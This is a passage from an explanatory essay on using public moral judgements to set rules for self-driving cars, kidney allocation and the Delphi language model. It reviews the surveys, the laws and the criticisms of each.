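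Under the bill, the manufacturer must formally declare that its car meets these requirements before the Federal Motor Transport Authority approves it. The car's keeper must store data about accidents and near-accidents and hand them over on request. This gives the authority some way to judge a crash afterwards, as rule 8 recommends. It is less clear how an inspector would detect a forbidden weighting in software that learned to drive from examples and has no explicit weight for age.

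The clause was in force in May 2026, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German parliament's research service. The clause does not cover cars in which a human must take over on request. The law lists separate requirements for those cars, with no rule about weighing lives. A government bill introduced in early 2026 would simplify the name of that category. In May 2026, parliament amended the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr's *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), the regulation that implements the 2021 law.

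The clause has hardly been tested in practice. The research service found no significant market for either kind of car, although many German cities were running trials of driverless public transport. In early 2026, Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced that they would drop the systems that need a human on standby because they were expensive and few customers wanted them.

### European and British alternatives

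*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) gives non-binding recommendations from an expert group advising the European Commission. Jean-François Bonnefon, who chaired the group, had also helped to run the Moral Machine, but the group did not propose that cars should follow the players' preferences. It warned that letting a car actively choose to hit a particular person may be unethical and illegal.

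The group treats a dilemma as an extreme case of ordinary risk management. A car's behaviour in a crash is acceptable by default if the car distributed risk properly throughout the events leading up to it and could not reasonably have prevented the dilemma. The group defines proper distribution by comparing how much harm each category of road user suffers with how much time its members spend on the road. If cyclists suffer a disproportionate share of the harm, cars may have to slow down near them or give them more space.

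This approach can benefit children without treating their lives as worth more. The group suggests that cars might be more cautious around young children because their movements are harder to predict. Slowing down for a child at the kerb does not break the German rule, because it doesn't involve choosing between two lives. Some of the public's wish to protect children could therefore influence how cars drive, even though the law forbids using it to decide whom they hit.

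Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer overall. The Act itself has no counterpart to the German clause on personal characteristics. A standard for overall safety also does not determine who benefits, since self-driving cars could reduce total deaths while making the roads more dangerous for cyclists.

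### Would the public rebel?

Awad and colleagues expected rules like Germany's ban on considering age to provoke a backlash. They argued that ethicists' work on such rules would be useless if citizens refused to use the cars. In 2019 Barry Dewitt, Baruch Fischhoff and Nils-Eric Sahlin objected in a letter to *Nature*, calling the experiment "no basis for policymaking" in the title.

The warning is a forecast that people would reject the cars over such a rule. A YouGov poll, *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, allows a rough comparison between countries. According to Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars*, 26 per cent of people in Germany would feel comfortable riding in a self-driving car, the same as in France and slightly fewer than in Italy (28 per cent) and Spain (30 per cent). In Britain the figure is only 20 per cent. The German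 ban has not made Germans unusually hostile, although most of them have probably never heard of it or encountered a car that it covers.

People have many other reasons for unease. More than 60 per cent of Britons in the YouGov poll expected driverless vehicles to have a bad effect on jobs, which worried them more than safety. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) found that 71 per cent of Americans would be uncomfortable riding in one. Among those who had ridden in one, 40 per cent said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5 per cent of the rest. Some of that gap must exist because people who are already comfortable with the cars are more likely to ride in them, but if experience also reassures people, unease before the cars arrive is a poor guide to how many will eventually refuse them.

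Two surveys offer Awad and colleagues more support. Business Motoring's *UK is most concerned in Europe about self-driving cars* reports research by the insurer Allianz in which about 71 per cent of respondents in most of the European countries surveyed worried about whether the cars could make ethical decisions in critical situations. Auto Express's *Only 13% of Europeans would get in a self-driving car, survey finds* describes a survey by the carmaker XPeng, which has a commercial interest in the subject. In that survey, 53 per cent had little or no trust in AI to take over the driving or make emergency decisions.

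So the public does care about what cars do in emergencies. But nearly as many or more of Allianz's British respondents worried about unpredictable situations (74 per cent), unreliable technology (73 per cent) and a lack of testing (over 70 per cent). Since they endorsed every concern at about the same rate, they may have been expressing a general distrust. The figures also don't show what respondents would regard as an ethical decision. Someone who worries about it may want cars to save children first, or may fear that cars will rank people at all. People's outrage at cars programmed to kill a particular group fits the second possibility.

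Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, describes a real controversy over driverless taxis, which began when a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 switched off traffic lights across a third of the city. Waymo's taxis treated the dead lights as four-way stops, and some waited for confirmation from remote staff, who could not keep up with the requests. Cars blocked junctions with their hazard lights on, and a city supervisor called for a hearing. Nobody was hurt, but people objected that the cars were too cautious to get out of the way. Survey questions about whether to spare a boy or an elderly man would not have predicted this complaint.

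### Are crash dilemmas the wrong question?

Several critics think designers should not be considering these dilemmas at all. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids argued in 2016 that programming a car differs from deciding a trolley case, in part because the programmer faces risks rather than certain outcomes. In *Never Mind the Trolley* (2018), Johannes Himmelreich discussed everyday situations instead, such as approaching a pedestrian crossing. Julian De Freitas and colleagues argued in 2020 and 2021 that real dilemmas are rare and hard for a car to detect, and proposed that designers focus on practical tests of sensible driving.

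The German and European experts partly agree. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving conceded in 2017 that no car had the information that textbook dilemmas assume, such as a reliable forecast of who would be hurt by each manoeuvre. Bonnefon and colleagues on the European group added that it may be hard to say when ordinary risk management turns into a dilemma. Engineers would almost certainly save more lives by spending another month on brakes than on a rule about age, because a car that brakes early enough doesn't have to choose between two victims.

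Awad and colleagues reply that we need to agree on a rule no matter how rare dilemmas are. This is true if a car would otherwise do something unacceptable, but a car that always brakes hard in its lane already has a rule. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan have a better answer in their 2019 article *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*. A bull bar is a metal frame that protects the front of a vehicle but makes it more dangerous to pedestrians. A driver who fits one isn't choosing a victim, but if enough drivers do so, more pedestrians will die. Small design choices in driverless cars can also shift deaths from one group to another, and the shift is visible only in the statistics.

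Suppose a car overtakes a cyclist on a narrow road. The more room it leaves her, the closer it comes to oncoming traffic, which endangers its passenger. These invented figures show the deaths in every 10 million such manoeuvres:

| Gap between car and cyclist | Cyclists killed | Passengers killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 1.5 metres | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 2 metres | 2 | 5 | 7 |

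A programmer who wants the fewest deaths will choose 1.5 metres. If she counts a passenger's death as four times as bad as a cyclist's, the weighted totals become 10, 11 and 22, and she will choose 1 metre. If she counts a cyclist's death as four times as bad as a passenger's, they become 25, 14 and 13, and she will choose 2 metres. Moving from 1 metre to 1.5 means three fewer cyclists and one more passenger die, although no car decides to kill anyone.

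The European group's recommendations allow cars to give cyclists more room only if this does not raise the harm to other road users above its current level. If human drivers making the same manoeuvre now kill eight cyclists and three passengers, this rules out 2 metres, because five passengers would die, but permits 1 metre and 1.5 metres. Of these, the programmer would choose 1.5 metres to protect cyclists. She does not need to decide whose life is worth more, but she has to accept that today's level of risk is a fair baseline.

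The table also leaves out the option of waiting behind the cyclist until the road is clear, which protects both people but delays the car. Bonnefon and colleagues call slowing down and taking preventive action the best solution. But a moving car poses some risk however slowly it drives, so somebody has to decide how much delay is acceptable and who should bear the remaining risk.

This reply is a better defense of the general problem than of the Moral Machine's data. To choose the gap, a programmer needs to know how strong a preference is, which the game did not measure. She also has no use for a preference between executives and homeless people, because the car has no reason to identify either. The German study in which people positioned a car between two other road users is much closer to the decision she has to make.

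Waymo's published safety record also consists of statistics about ordinary driving. Slotkin reports that, by the company's own count, its cars had driven over 220 million miles with 94 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Injuries to pedestrians were down by 93 per cent and crashes with cyclists by 84 per cent. Slotkin adds that peer-reviewed analyses have reached similar conclusions. Regulators could use such figures to check whether one group was benefiting much less than another, though the figures don't show what a Waymo car would do in a dilemma. The cars are also designed to stop and request help in unclear situations, as they did during the power cut.

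### What the car takes a pedestrian to be

A car can also distribute risk before it chooses a manoeuvre, when its software identifies what the camera shows. The software typically gives each possible object a probability and picks the most likely one. Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022) point out in *What Should AI See?* that this treats all mistakes as equally bad, even though failing to detect a person can kill, while detecting one who isn't there only causes needless braking. They add that the German, European and international ethics guidelines do not explicitly mention this problem.

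The alternative is to give each mistake a penalty and choose the label with the lowest expected penalty. In Chan and colleagues' example, the software estimates that a patch of the image is 60 per cent likely to be street and 40 per cent likely to be a dog, and missing a dog is twice as bad as detecting one that isn't there. Calling the patch "street" has an expected penalty of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, and calling it "dog" has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The software should therefore choose "dog", although street is more likely.

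The same reasoning gives a threshold for people. If overlooking a person is *c* times as bad as a false alarm, and the only alternative is empty road, the software should act as if a person is there whenever the probability exceeds 1 / (1 + *c*). This threshold is 50 per cent when *c* is 1 and 5 per cent when *c* is 19. At the lower threshold, the car will overlook fewer people but brake far more often for shadows. Too many false alarms would make the car unusable, and sudden braking is itself risky.

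Chan and colleagues, some of whom worked for Volkswagen, asked the public how serious it would be for a driverless car to confuse one kind of object with another in real street scenes. Visitors to their online survey made 5,045 proposals between June 2019 and November 2020. Unlike Moral Machine players, they were judging an error that driverless cars actually make. But they were also volunteers on a website, and it is hard to judge how serious a false alarm is without knowing how often it would happen.

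The answers differed significantly between men and women, and between people who answered as passengers and people who answered as other road users. Applying the different sets of costs to image-recognition software changed how reliably it detected pedestrians at a dangerous distance from the car. A manufacturer that surveyed only its customers could therefore end up with a car that detects pedestrians less reliably, even without programming it to put passengers first. Chan and colleagues neither recommend nor advise against using their respondents' costs in real cars.

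## Public judgements about who should get a kidney

Kidney allocation is a fairer test than car crashes of whether crowdsourced judgements are useful for writing rules. There are too few kidneys for everyone who needs one, so transplant programmes choose between patients all the time, while choices between victims are rare on the road. Committees can also debate the allocation rules for months, and doctors can check a match before anyone operates.

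Algorithms already help decide who gets a kidney in kidney exchanges. Each patient in an exchange has a friend or relative who is willing to donate but medically incompatible, and the patients swap donors. If Ann's husband can give to Bob and Bob's sister can give to Ann, both patients get a kidney. A large exchange has too many possible swaps for a person to search, so an algorithm finds the set that allows the most transplants. Sometimes several sets allow the same number. If Ann's husband could also give to Carl, and Carl's brother could give to Ann, the algorithm would have to leave out either Bob or Carl.

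Most exchanges also give patients weights, which a committee often sets in an ad hoc and opaque way. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues tried taking the weights from public judgements instead, and used them only to break ties.

### Asking first what should count

Freedman and colleagues began by asking 100 people on Mechanical Turk to name four patient features that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account, and four that it ought not to. Respondents named age 80 times as a feature that should count and 10 times as one that should not. The counts were 53 and 5 for health problems that people can partly control, such as those linked to diet or drug use, and 44 and 9 for other health problems. Having dependents came fourth (18 and 5), followed by a criminal record (9 and 4). The researchers dropped every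 feature that more people opposed than supported, including race, which most respondents thought unacceptable, and then kept only the top three.

This is a modest form of screening, which means discarding a judgement because it comes from prejudice, error or an irrelevant influence. It removes the feature before anyone can use it to make a biased choice. The Moral Machine's designers picked the features, and players then ranked people by a status that most players rejected on the sliders.

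However, the screen removes only biases that most people reject. If a majority had thought that immigrants should wait longer, immigration status would have passed the screen. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that hidden biases can also remain. Their survey also recorded what came to people's minds, which is not quite the same as what they believe. The instructions gave age as an example, which probably led more people to mention it. Many more people might have supported using criminal records if the survey had asked about them directly.

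### From choices to a tie-break

For the second survey, Freedman and colleagues recruited another 289 people and gave each feature two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before the diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These values make eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs. Every respondent judged all 28 pairs, for 8,092 choices in total, and took seven minutes on average.

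The researchers turned the choices into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their matches. If patient *i* has the score pᵢ and patient *j* has the score pⱼ, then:

P(respondent chooses *i* over *j*) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

A computer finds the scores that best fit all the choices. Only their ratios matter, so the researchers set the highest to 1.

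| Age | Drinking before diagnosis | Other health | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | rare | healthy | 1.000 |
| 30 | rare | cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | heavy | healthy | 0.103 |
| 70 | rare | healthy | 0.070 |
| 30 | heavy | cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | rare | cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70 | heavy | healthy | 0.011 |
| 70 | heavy | cancer in remission | 0.003 |

According to the model, about 81 per cent of respondents would choose the first patient over the second (1 / 1.236). The first patient's score is four times as high, but Freedman and colleagues point out that this doesn't make saving him four times as important. The scores reflect how reliably people prefer one patient to another, not how strongly.

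The scores never affect how many people get a kidney. The algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants without using the scores, then picks the set of swaps with the highest total score among those that reach this number. It would therefore always choose transplants for two 70-year-old heavy drinkers over a transplant for one healthy 30-year-old. One reason for this design is that the survey never asked anyone to weigh two patients against three, so the researchers thought it wrong to use the answers to make such choices.

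The researchers tested the method in 20 simulations, each covering five years of daily matching. The algorithm matched about 61.7 per cent of the pairs with or without the scores. Every kind of patient had roughly the same chance of a match without the scores, but using them to break ties led the algorithm to match patients at the top of the table nearly twice as often as patients at the bottom. Almost all of this change affected pairs who are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB, and it made a large difference to these patients' chances of a transplant.

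When Freedman and colleagues replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones, from 1 down to 0.993, the results were nearly the same, so the order of the patients mattered but the exact scores hardly did. This makes it less of a problem if the survey measured the strength of people's preferences badly, but it also means that a narrow majority can have the same effect as a large one. The scores imply that about 60 per cent of respondents would choose the healthy 30-year-old who drank heavily over the healthy 70-year-old who did not, yet the algorithm would choose the younger patient every time the two were tied.

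Freedman and colleagues do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange. They say a real exchange would need finer distinctions than two ages, medical advice on matters such as the outlook for someone whose cancer is in remission, and input from patients, donors and surgeons.

### The same question on another day

All these respondents answered in a single session. Three of the same researchers later helped to test whether people give the same answers on different days. For *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked Americans on the survey website Prolific to choose between pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs, including six that appeared in every session. The researchers shuffled the patients' positions and the order of their features in these six pairs so that people would be less likely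 to recognise them. They analysed answers from the 19 participants in the first study and 52 in the second who gave at least 300 answers.

Three of the six repeated pairs were easy, and participants almost never changed their answers on them. Others were close. In one, Patient A would gain 10 years of life, supports an elderly relative and has waited five years, while Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents and has waited three. The two also differ in weight and in how many hours they could work after the transplant. Participants chose Patient A 52.9 per cent of the time.

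On the four pairs that divided participants, people departed from their own usual choice an average of 10 to 14 per cent of the time, though the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 18 per cent. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study made the same choice every time on all six pairs.

These figures understate how often two sessions conflict. Someone who picks Patient A on eight days out of ten counts as 80 per cent stable, but her answers differ in 16 of the 45 possible pairs of days, or 36 per cent. The useful range of the scale is also narrower than it appears. Someone who tossed a coin every time would score about 62 per cent on average over ten sessions, because one answer would usually come up more often than the other.

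Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the reversals. In the second study, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For the pair described above, those answers took 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual choice. People also reversed more often when the weights fitted to their other answers gave the two patients similar scores. Similarly, Moral Machine players were slower when a model gave both options similar probabilities. These results suggest that people hesitate over such pairs because they find them hard.

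### What reversals do to a model

Reversals may do less harm than expected when a survey includes many people. Suppose 80 per cent of people usually favour Patient A, and everyone departs from their usual choice 14 per cent of the time. A survey on a single day would then find about 72 per cent favouring Patient A (0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.14). Wavering makes the public look more divided than it is, but it doesn't change the majority's choice unless something moves many people in the same direction at once, such as a news story about a young mother on dialysis.

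A model of one person's choices cannot average out inconsistent answers across many people. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and used it to predict that person's choice between every possible pair of patients. In the second study, predictions for the same person from different sessions matched on 79.6 per cent of pairs. Part of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to so few answers. When the researchers simulated a respondent who always followed one fixed rule, the predictions from different sessions still matched on only 88.6 per cent of pairs. Real changes in how people decide may therefore account for about nine of the 20 percentage points of disagreement.

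Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that models of different people agreed on 73.4 per cent of pairs, nearly as often as models of the same person. The comparison is a little unfair, because they fitted the models of different people to all of each person's sessions, which makes those models more precise. The six-point gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others.

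Close pairs reveal more about a person's priorities than pairs in which one patient is better off on every count, because they show where the person draws the line between patients. The most informative answers are therefore also the least reliable. A survey that asks each question only once can't test whether the answers meet Rawls's condition of stability. Boerstler and colleagues conclude that nobody should base kidney allocation policy on studies that don't test for changes over time. However, their samples are small, and their participants had no stake in the outcome. Doctors or patients might waver less, or for different reasons.

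Some people may switch answers because they are indifferent, a stable view that a forced choice can't record. Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, let respondents say they were indifferent. They asked 193 people to compare policies for allocating critical care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic, describing each policy by its overall results instead of by individual patients. Their software chose each question based on earlier answers and allowed for some inconsistency. According to *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), how well such adaptive questioning works depends partly on what researchers assume about people's preferences, and researchers should first consider how much the answers are likely to vary.

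### Rules of thumb that a weighted sum misses

A record of clicks can show that people waver, but not how they reason. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews from 2024 in which 20 Americans were asked to explain their choices aloud. Each person imagined sitting on a hospital committee that was writing rules for allocating kidneys, said which features should count, and chose one patient from each of three pairs. People in the earlier study had wavered on two of these pairs.

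Most models in this field, including the preference vectors of the Moral Machine's voting system, give each feature a fixed weight and add up the results. Some of the 20 interviewees reasoned this way. One gave Patient A three points and Patient B two, then checked which points mattered more. But half used cut-offs or otherwise transformed a feature before weighing it. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others ignored waiting time until it approached five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

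A fixed weight cannot represent such a cut-off. Suppose a woman thinks that having any dependents is worth eight extra years of life, but that their number doesn't matter. She makes two choices:

- She prefers a patient with one dependent to a patient with none who would gain five more years.
- She prefers a patient with one dependent who would gain five more years to a patient with three dependents.

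If each year is worth 1 point and each dependent *d* points, the first choice requires *d* to be more than 5. The second requires two additional dependents to be worth less than five years, so *d* must be less than 2.5. No value of *d* satisfies both, so the model will get at least one of her choices wrong and treat it as noise, although she applied her rule perfectly.

People also weighed features differently depending on the context. One man gave more weight to waiting time in the third pair than in the second, because the patients in the third pair were more alike in other ways. Some people counted only young dependents. Several dealt with hard cases by ignoring small differences until one decisive feature was left, but they disagreed on which one. Given the same two patients, one person chose by years of life gained and another by time on the waiting list.

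Four of the 20 people changed their minds as they talked. One had said that a patient's future working hours should not matter, but then found himself using them as a sign of quality of life. He had found a reason to change his view, so he was not just wavering. If the reason is good, a model should use his later view, but a fixed set of weights fitted to all his answers would mix it with his earlier one. Six people were unsure of their judgements, and some said that more information about the patients might change them. One chose a patient and added that she "wouldn't sleep well after making this decision".

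The interviews also include reasons that a weight doesn't show. Some people counted heavy drinking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney. Others thought that patients who had ignored warnings deserved less priority. Doctors can check the first reason against the evidence, but the second needs a moral argument. Either reason could explain the low scores of the heavy drinkers in Freedman and colleagues' survey.

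A weighted sum can still fit the woman in the example if the modeller adds a separate term for having any dependents at all. But different people need different terms, and each new term requires more answers to estimate. A simple model may also predict most choices well without following the reasoning people used to make them. That may be enough for a forecast, but a patient passed over for a kidney can reasonably ask for the reason, and the reason found in the model might be one that nobody had in mind. Keswani and colleagues suggest combining decision rules with weights, and adding short interviews to surveys.

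Twenty people are too few to show how common each way of thinking is, and the reasons people give in interviews may not be the ones behind their decisions. When the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many participants said that assigning weights to features came closest to their own, but they could say only which weights were larger, not how large. Most also wanted AI to play a limited part, and 17 of the 20 called for caution and substantial human oversight.

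### A survey that advises a committee

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the rules for allocating organs in the United States, has used a survey in this more limited way. Its existing kidney rules place patients in ranked classes, and nobody in a lower class can come before anyone in a higher one. The network wants to replace the classes with a single score for each patient, a system it calls continuous distribution. *Update on Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata* (Larkin and White, 2022) describes how the network asked people what the score should emphasise.

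Between 27 January and 23 March 2022, 431 people completed an exercise about kidneys and 390 completed one about pancreases. Transplant hospital staff were the largest group. Patients, their relatives, other professionals and a few members of the general public also took part. Participants compared two patients who were identical except that each had an extreme value of a different feature, such as a medically urgent patient and one who was very hard to match biologically. They rated the difference in importance from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme).

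The method, called the analytic hierarchy process, turns these ratings into weights. If someone rates urgency as four times as important as waiting time, and waiting time as twice as important as distance, then urgency should be eight times as important as distance. The weights are in the ratio 8:2:1, or about 73, 18 and 9 per cent. When the ratings are inconsistent, the method produces compromise weights.

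Participants gave the most weight to urgency for kidneys and to being hard to match for pancreases, and the least to living close to the donor hospital for both. Different groups gave broadly similar weights, so the over-representation of hospital staff is less of a concern. Participants could not weigh a patient's drinking or criminal record, because the network had chosen the features to comply with federal law and regulations. The network therefore screened the features before the survey began, as Freedman and colleagues had done, but it used law and expert judgement instead of a count of responses.

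The planned score is also a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight × rating × donor modifier)

The rating scores a patient on one feature, usually from 0 to 1. The committees had to choose the ratings themselves because the survey asked only about extremes. Some ratings allow for cut-offs like those Keswani and colleagues' interviewees used. For distance, a patient gets the full rating up to 50 nautical miles from the donor, 85 per cent of it at 250 miles and 25 per cent at 500. The donor modifier lets a weight depend on the kidney. For example, patients who need a kidney after a liver transplant get extra priority for most kidneys, but not for the best fifth. A weighted sum can therefore represent fairly complicated rules, as long as people have decided what those rules should be.

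Larkin and White warn that the exercise was not a public opinion survey, and say that its weights would guide the committees but not bind them. The committees used the results as a baseline and asked for simulations of five policies. One was the current system, and another stayed close to the results. A third raised the weight of transplant outcomes from 10 to 40 per cent. A fourth raised the weight of distance from 10 to 30 per cent, although the participants had ranked distance last. The fifth gave distance more weight for kidneys that are hard to place.

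The survey's influence may have shrunk further since then. According to *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025), the survey supplied only an initial set of weights. The kidney committee then worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to search for weights that would achieve its own goals, such as matching long-lasting kidneys to patients with long life expectancies, without reducing access for patients with blood types O and B. In September 2023, the network's board added new aims, including reducing the number of donated kidneys that go unused. Respondents comparing two patients could hardly have taken that aim into account, since the number of unused kidneys depends on how hospitals respond to thousands of offers.

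A committee that adjusts the weights after seeing their consequences is using something close to the method of reflective equilibrium, with simulated results replacing some of the verdicts on particular cases. It can correct a weight that people chose without knowing its effects. But participants then can't easily tell whether their answers made any difference.

In January 2025, nearly three years after the exercise closed, the kidney score was still unfinished, and the committee expected to resume work on the weights that spring. One person who commented on the update, in OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025), wanted the network to examine whether small differences between scores were significant, and whether it might need categories after all. The studies of wavering give this concern some support, because if people can't reliably choose between two patients, a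 fraction of a point between the patients' scores may not reflect anyone's settled view.

The network has gone further with lungs. It ran a similar exercise for them and now uses a composite score. In February 2026, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) wrote to ask when the public could comment on proposed changes to that score and when the changes would take effect. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, has since reported that changes to the lung score are in force after the board took emergency action.

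## Language models trained and tested on crowd verdicts

The kidney surveys produced a few weights for one kind of decision, and a committee could accept or change them. In 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington used crowd verdicts to build Delphi, a program that takes a description of almost any everyday act and returns a moral verdict on it. Delphi is a language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from text and uses them to produce more text.

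In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) say they trained Delphi on examples instead of rules partly because rules can conflict. When a lie would protect a loved one's feelings, a rule against lying conflicts with a rule against hurting people, and there is no agreed formula for weighing them. The researchers also thought that scientists alone should not choose the moral principles a machine applies. A model trained on examples can learn fairly fine distinctions. Delphi rates killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

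### Where the examples came from

The training data, called the Commonsense Norm Bank, combine five existing collections of verdicts, mostly from paid online workers.

| Collection | What the workers did | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | wrote and labelled rules of thumb about everyday situations | 1,449,134 |
| Moral Stories | wrote short stories in which someone follows or breaks a rule | 144,000 |
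| Scruples | picked the less ethical of two actions | 28,296 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | judged whether social media posts were offensive | 28,242 |
| ETHICS | wrote and judged short, deliberately uncontroversial scenarios | 20,948 |

Social Chemistry, which supplies 87 per cent of the examples, started from about 104,000 situations. Many came from an advice column or from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. A worker might respond to a situation with the rule that it is rude to run a blender at 5 a.m.

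The 1.7 million examples greatly overstate the number of verdicts, because Social Chemistry contains only 292,000 rules of thumb. Jiang and colleagues created more examples by turning statements into questions, adding context and varying the grammar. They also reversed rules automatically, so that Delphi would learn to reject statements such as "it is rude to protect the feelings of others". Each tale in Moral Stories supplies one moral and one immoral act, and each act appears in six forms, so the 144,000 examples come from about 12,000 stories. The variations help a model handle different phrasings, but they add no new evidence about what people think.

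In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) question the claim that these judgements are diverse. In the collections with demographic data on workers, most workers were white and lived in the United States. Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the general population. Delphi's developers acknowledged that the judgements mainly reflect English-speaking American culture.

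### What the accuracy figure measures

Delphi started as a general-purpose language model with 11 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's output. Further training adjusted them to make the workers' answers more probable. Talat and colleagues assume that the quantity to be maximised was roughly this:

Σₙ log p(jₙ | sₙ)

Here sₙ is a situation, jₙ is a worker's judgement of it, and p is the probability that the model gives to that judgement. Suppose 70 of 100 workers call an act rude and 30 call it okay. The model does best by giving "rude" a probability of 70 per cent. But if a website prints only the most probable answer, visitors will read that the act is rude and won't learn that 30 workers disagreed. The kidney algorithm likewise turned narrow majorities into fixed rankings.

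Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi was right 92.8 per cent of the time on examples not seen in training. This figure is the average of its scores on 1,000 open-ended answers and 1,000 yes-or-no answers, which Mechanical Turk workers checked. An answer counted as right if at least two of three workers found it plausible. This test is lenient because someone can find both "it's okay" and "it's rude" plausible for the same act. When Delphi had to sort acts into good, bad and up to the individual, it matched the recorded label 80.4 per cent of the time. Always giving the most common label would have scored 40.6 per cent.

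The paper compares Delphi's 92.8 per cent with 60.2 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-3, but the lower figure comes from a different measure, and GPT-3 had seen no examples of the task. After 30 examples, GPT-3 scored 82.8 per cent on the same kind of human rating as Delphi. Training on crowd verdicts therefore helped, but by ten points rather than 33. All these figures measure agreement with people much like those who supplied the training data, so a prejudice shared by both groups would count as a correct answer.

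### What visitors found

The Allen Institute put Delphi on a public website in October 2021, and people have since sent it more than four million queries. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that visitors easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers out of it. Other answers were odd. It answered that spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children was reasonable, spending $15 million was okay, and spending $15 billion was wasteful. According to Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us*, it rated becoming a robot as bad and becoming a cyborg as acceptable. Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas* reports that Delphi also had trouble with illegal acts. Its developers thought being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light, although an emergency might.

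Delphi outputs each verdict separately and has no step for comparing them, so it cannot remove conflicts between them as reflective equilibrium requires.

Within days, the developers added a disclaimer to the website, and soon visitors had to tick three boxes accepting its terms before they could ask anything. The developers also replaced the original model with an improved version, Delphi+. In the revised paper, they tested Delphi against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, tried to reduce the model's social biases, and no longer presented ranking two acts against each other as an intended use.

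Jiang, Hwang and colleagues also changed their account of moral theory. The first version of their paper called it "arbitrary and simplistic" to apply ethical theories to complex real situations. The revised version, which the philosopher Regina Rini co-wrote, says that a model built only from crowd verdicts will absorb the crowd's prejudices, and that principles of justice should constrain it. They also changed the title from one about moving "towards machine ethics" to a question, and published the journal version as *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025). On the project's GitHub page, they now offer the dataset to people who fill in a form, and invite people to write to them to request the model.

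### When a prediction reads as an instruction

The developers describe Delphi as a model of what people think, not of what is right. Talat and colleagues reply that it does more than describe opinion, because a moral judgement is also an instruction about how to act. For example, Delphi responds to "drinking coffee if you're Mormon" with "you shouldn't". The reader gets an instruction, with no indication that it is a prediction of what certain American workers would have written. The response also mixes a religious rule with moral judgement.

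Talat and colleagues' second objection is to averaging people's moral verdicts. In 1907, the statistician Francis Galton reported that the average of fairgoers' guesses at an ox's weight was very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues think it a category error to treat morality in the same way, because a moral answer can't be checked by measurement. They give the example of hostility towards Roma people, which most people share in some parts of Europe. A model trained on verdicts from those places could reproduce that hostility as common sense.

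The Roma example does not prove that averaging moral judgments is a category error. If there are moral truths, as Savulescu and colleagues' comparison with eyewitnesses suggests, averaging may fail in this case because so many people share the same mistake. Galton's crowd would also have misjudged the ox's weight if everyone's view of the ox had been distorted in the same way.

Talat and colleagues also object that nobody can argue with Delphi. Societies gave up defending slavery because people disputed the majority view, whereas a model trained on the verdicts of one period preserves them. They also object that nobody is accountable for Delphi's answers, since the workers did not know how their judgements would be recombined, the developers say the views are not their own, and a program cannot be held responsible. Talat and colleagues would rather build in specific safety measures, as car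 makers do with seat belts, which protect passengers without any model of morality.

In the revised paper, Jiang and colleagues reply that their aim is strictly descriptive, and that drawing conclusions about what people or machines ought to do would need further argument. They add that the method is useful even if there are no moral truths, because it still shows what many people believe. If there are moral truths, refining and filtering common opinion may lead to them. They cite Rawls's 1951 procedure as a forerunner, but Rawls admitted only the verdicts of competent judges who had inquired carefully into an actual conflict, which a worker cannot do after reading one sentence about a stranger's quarrel.

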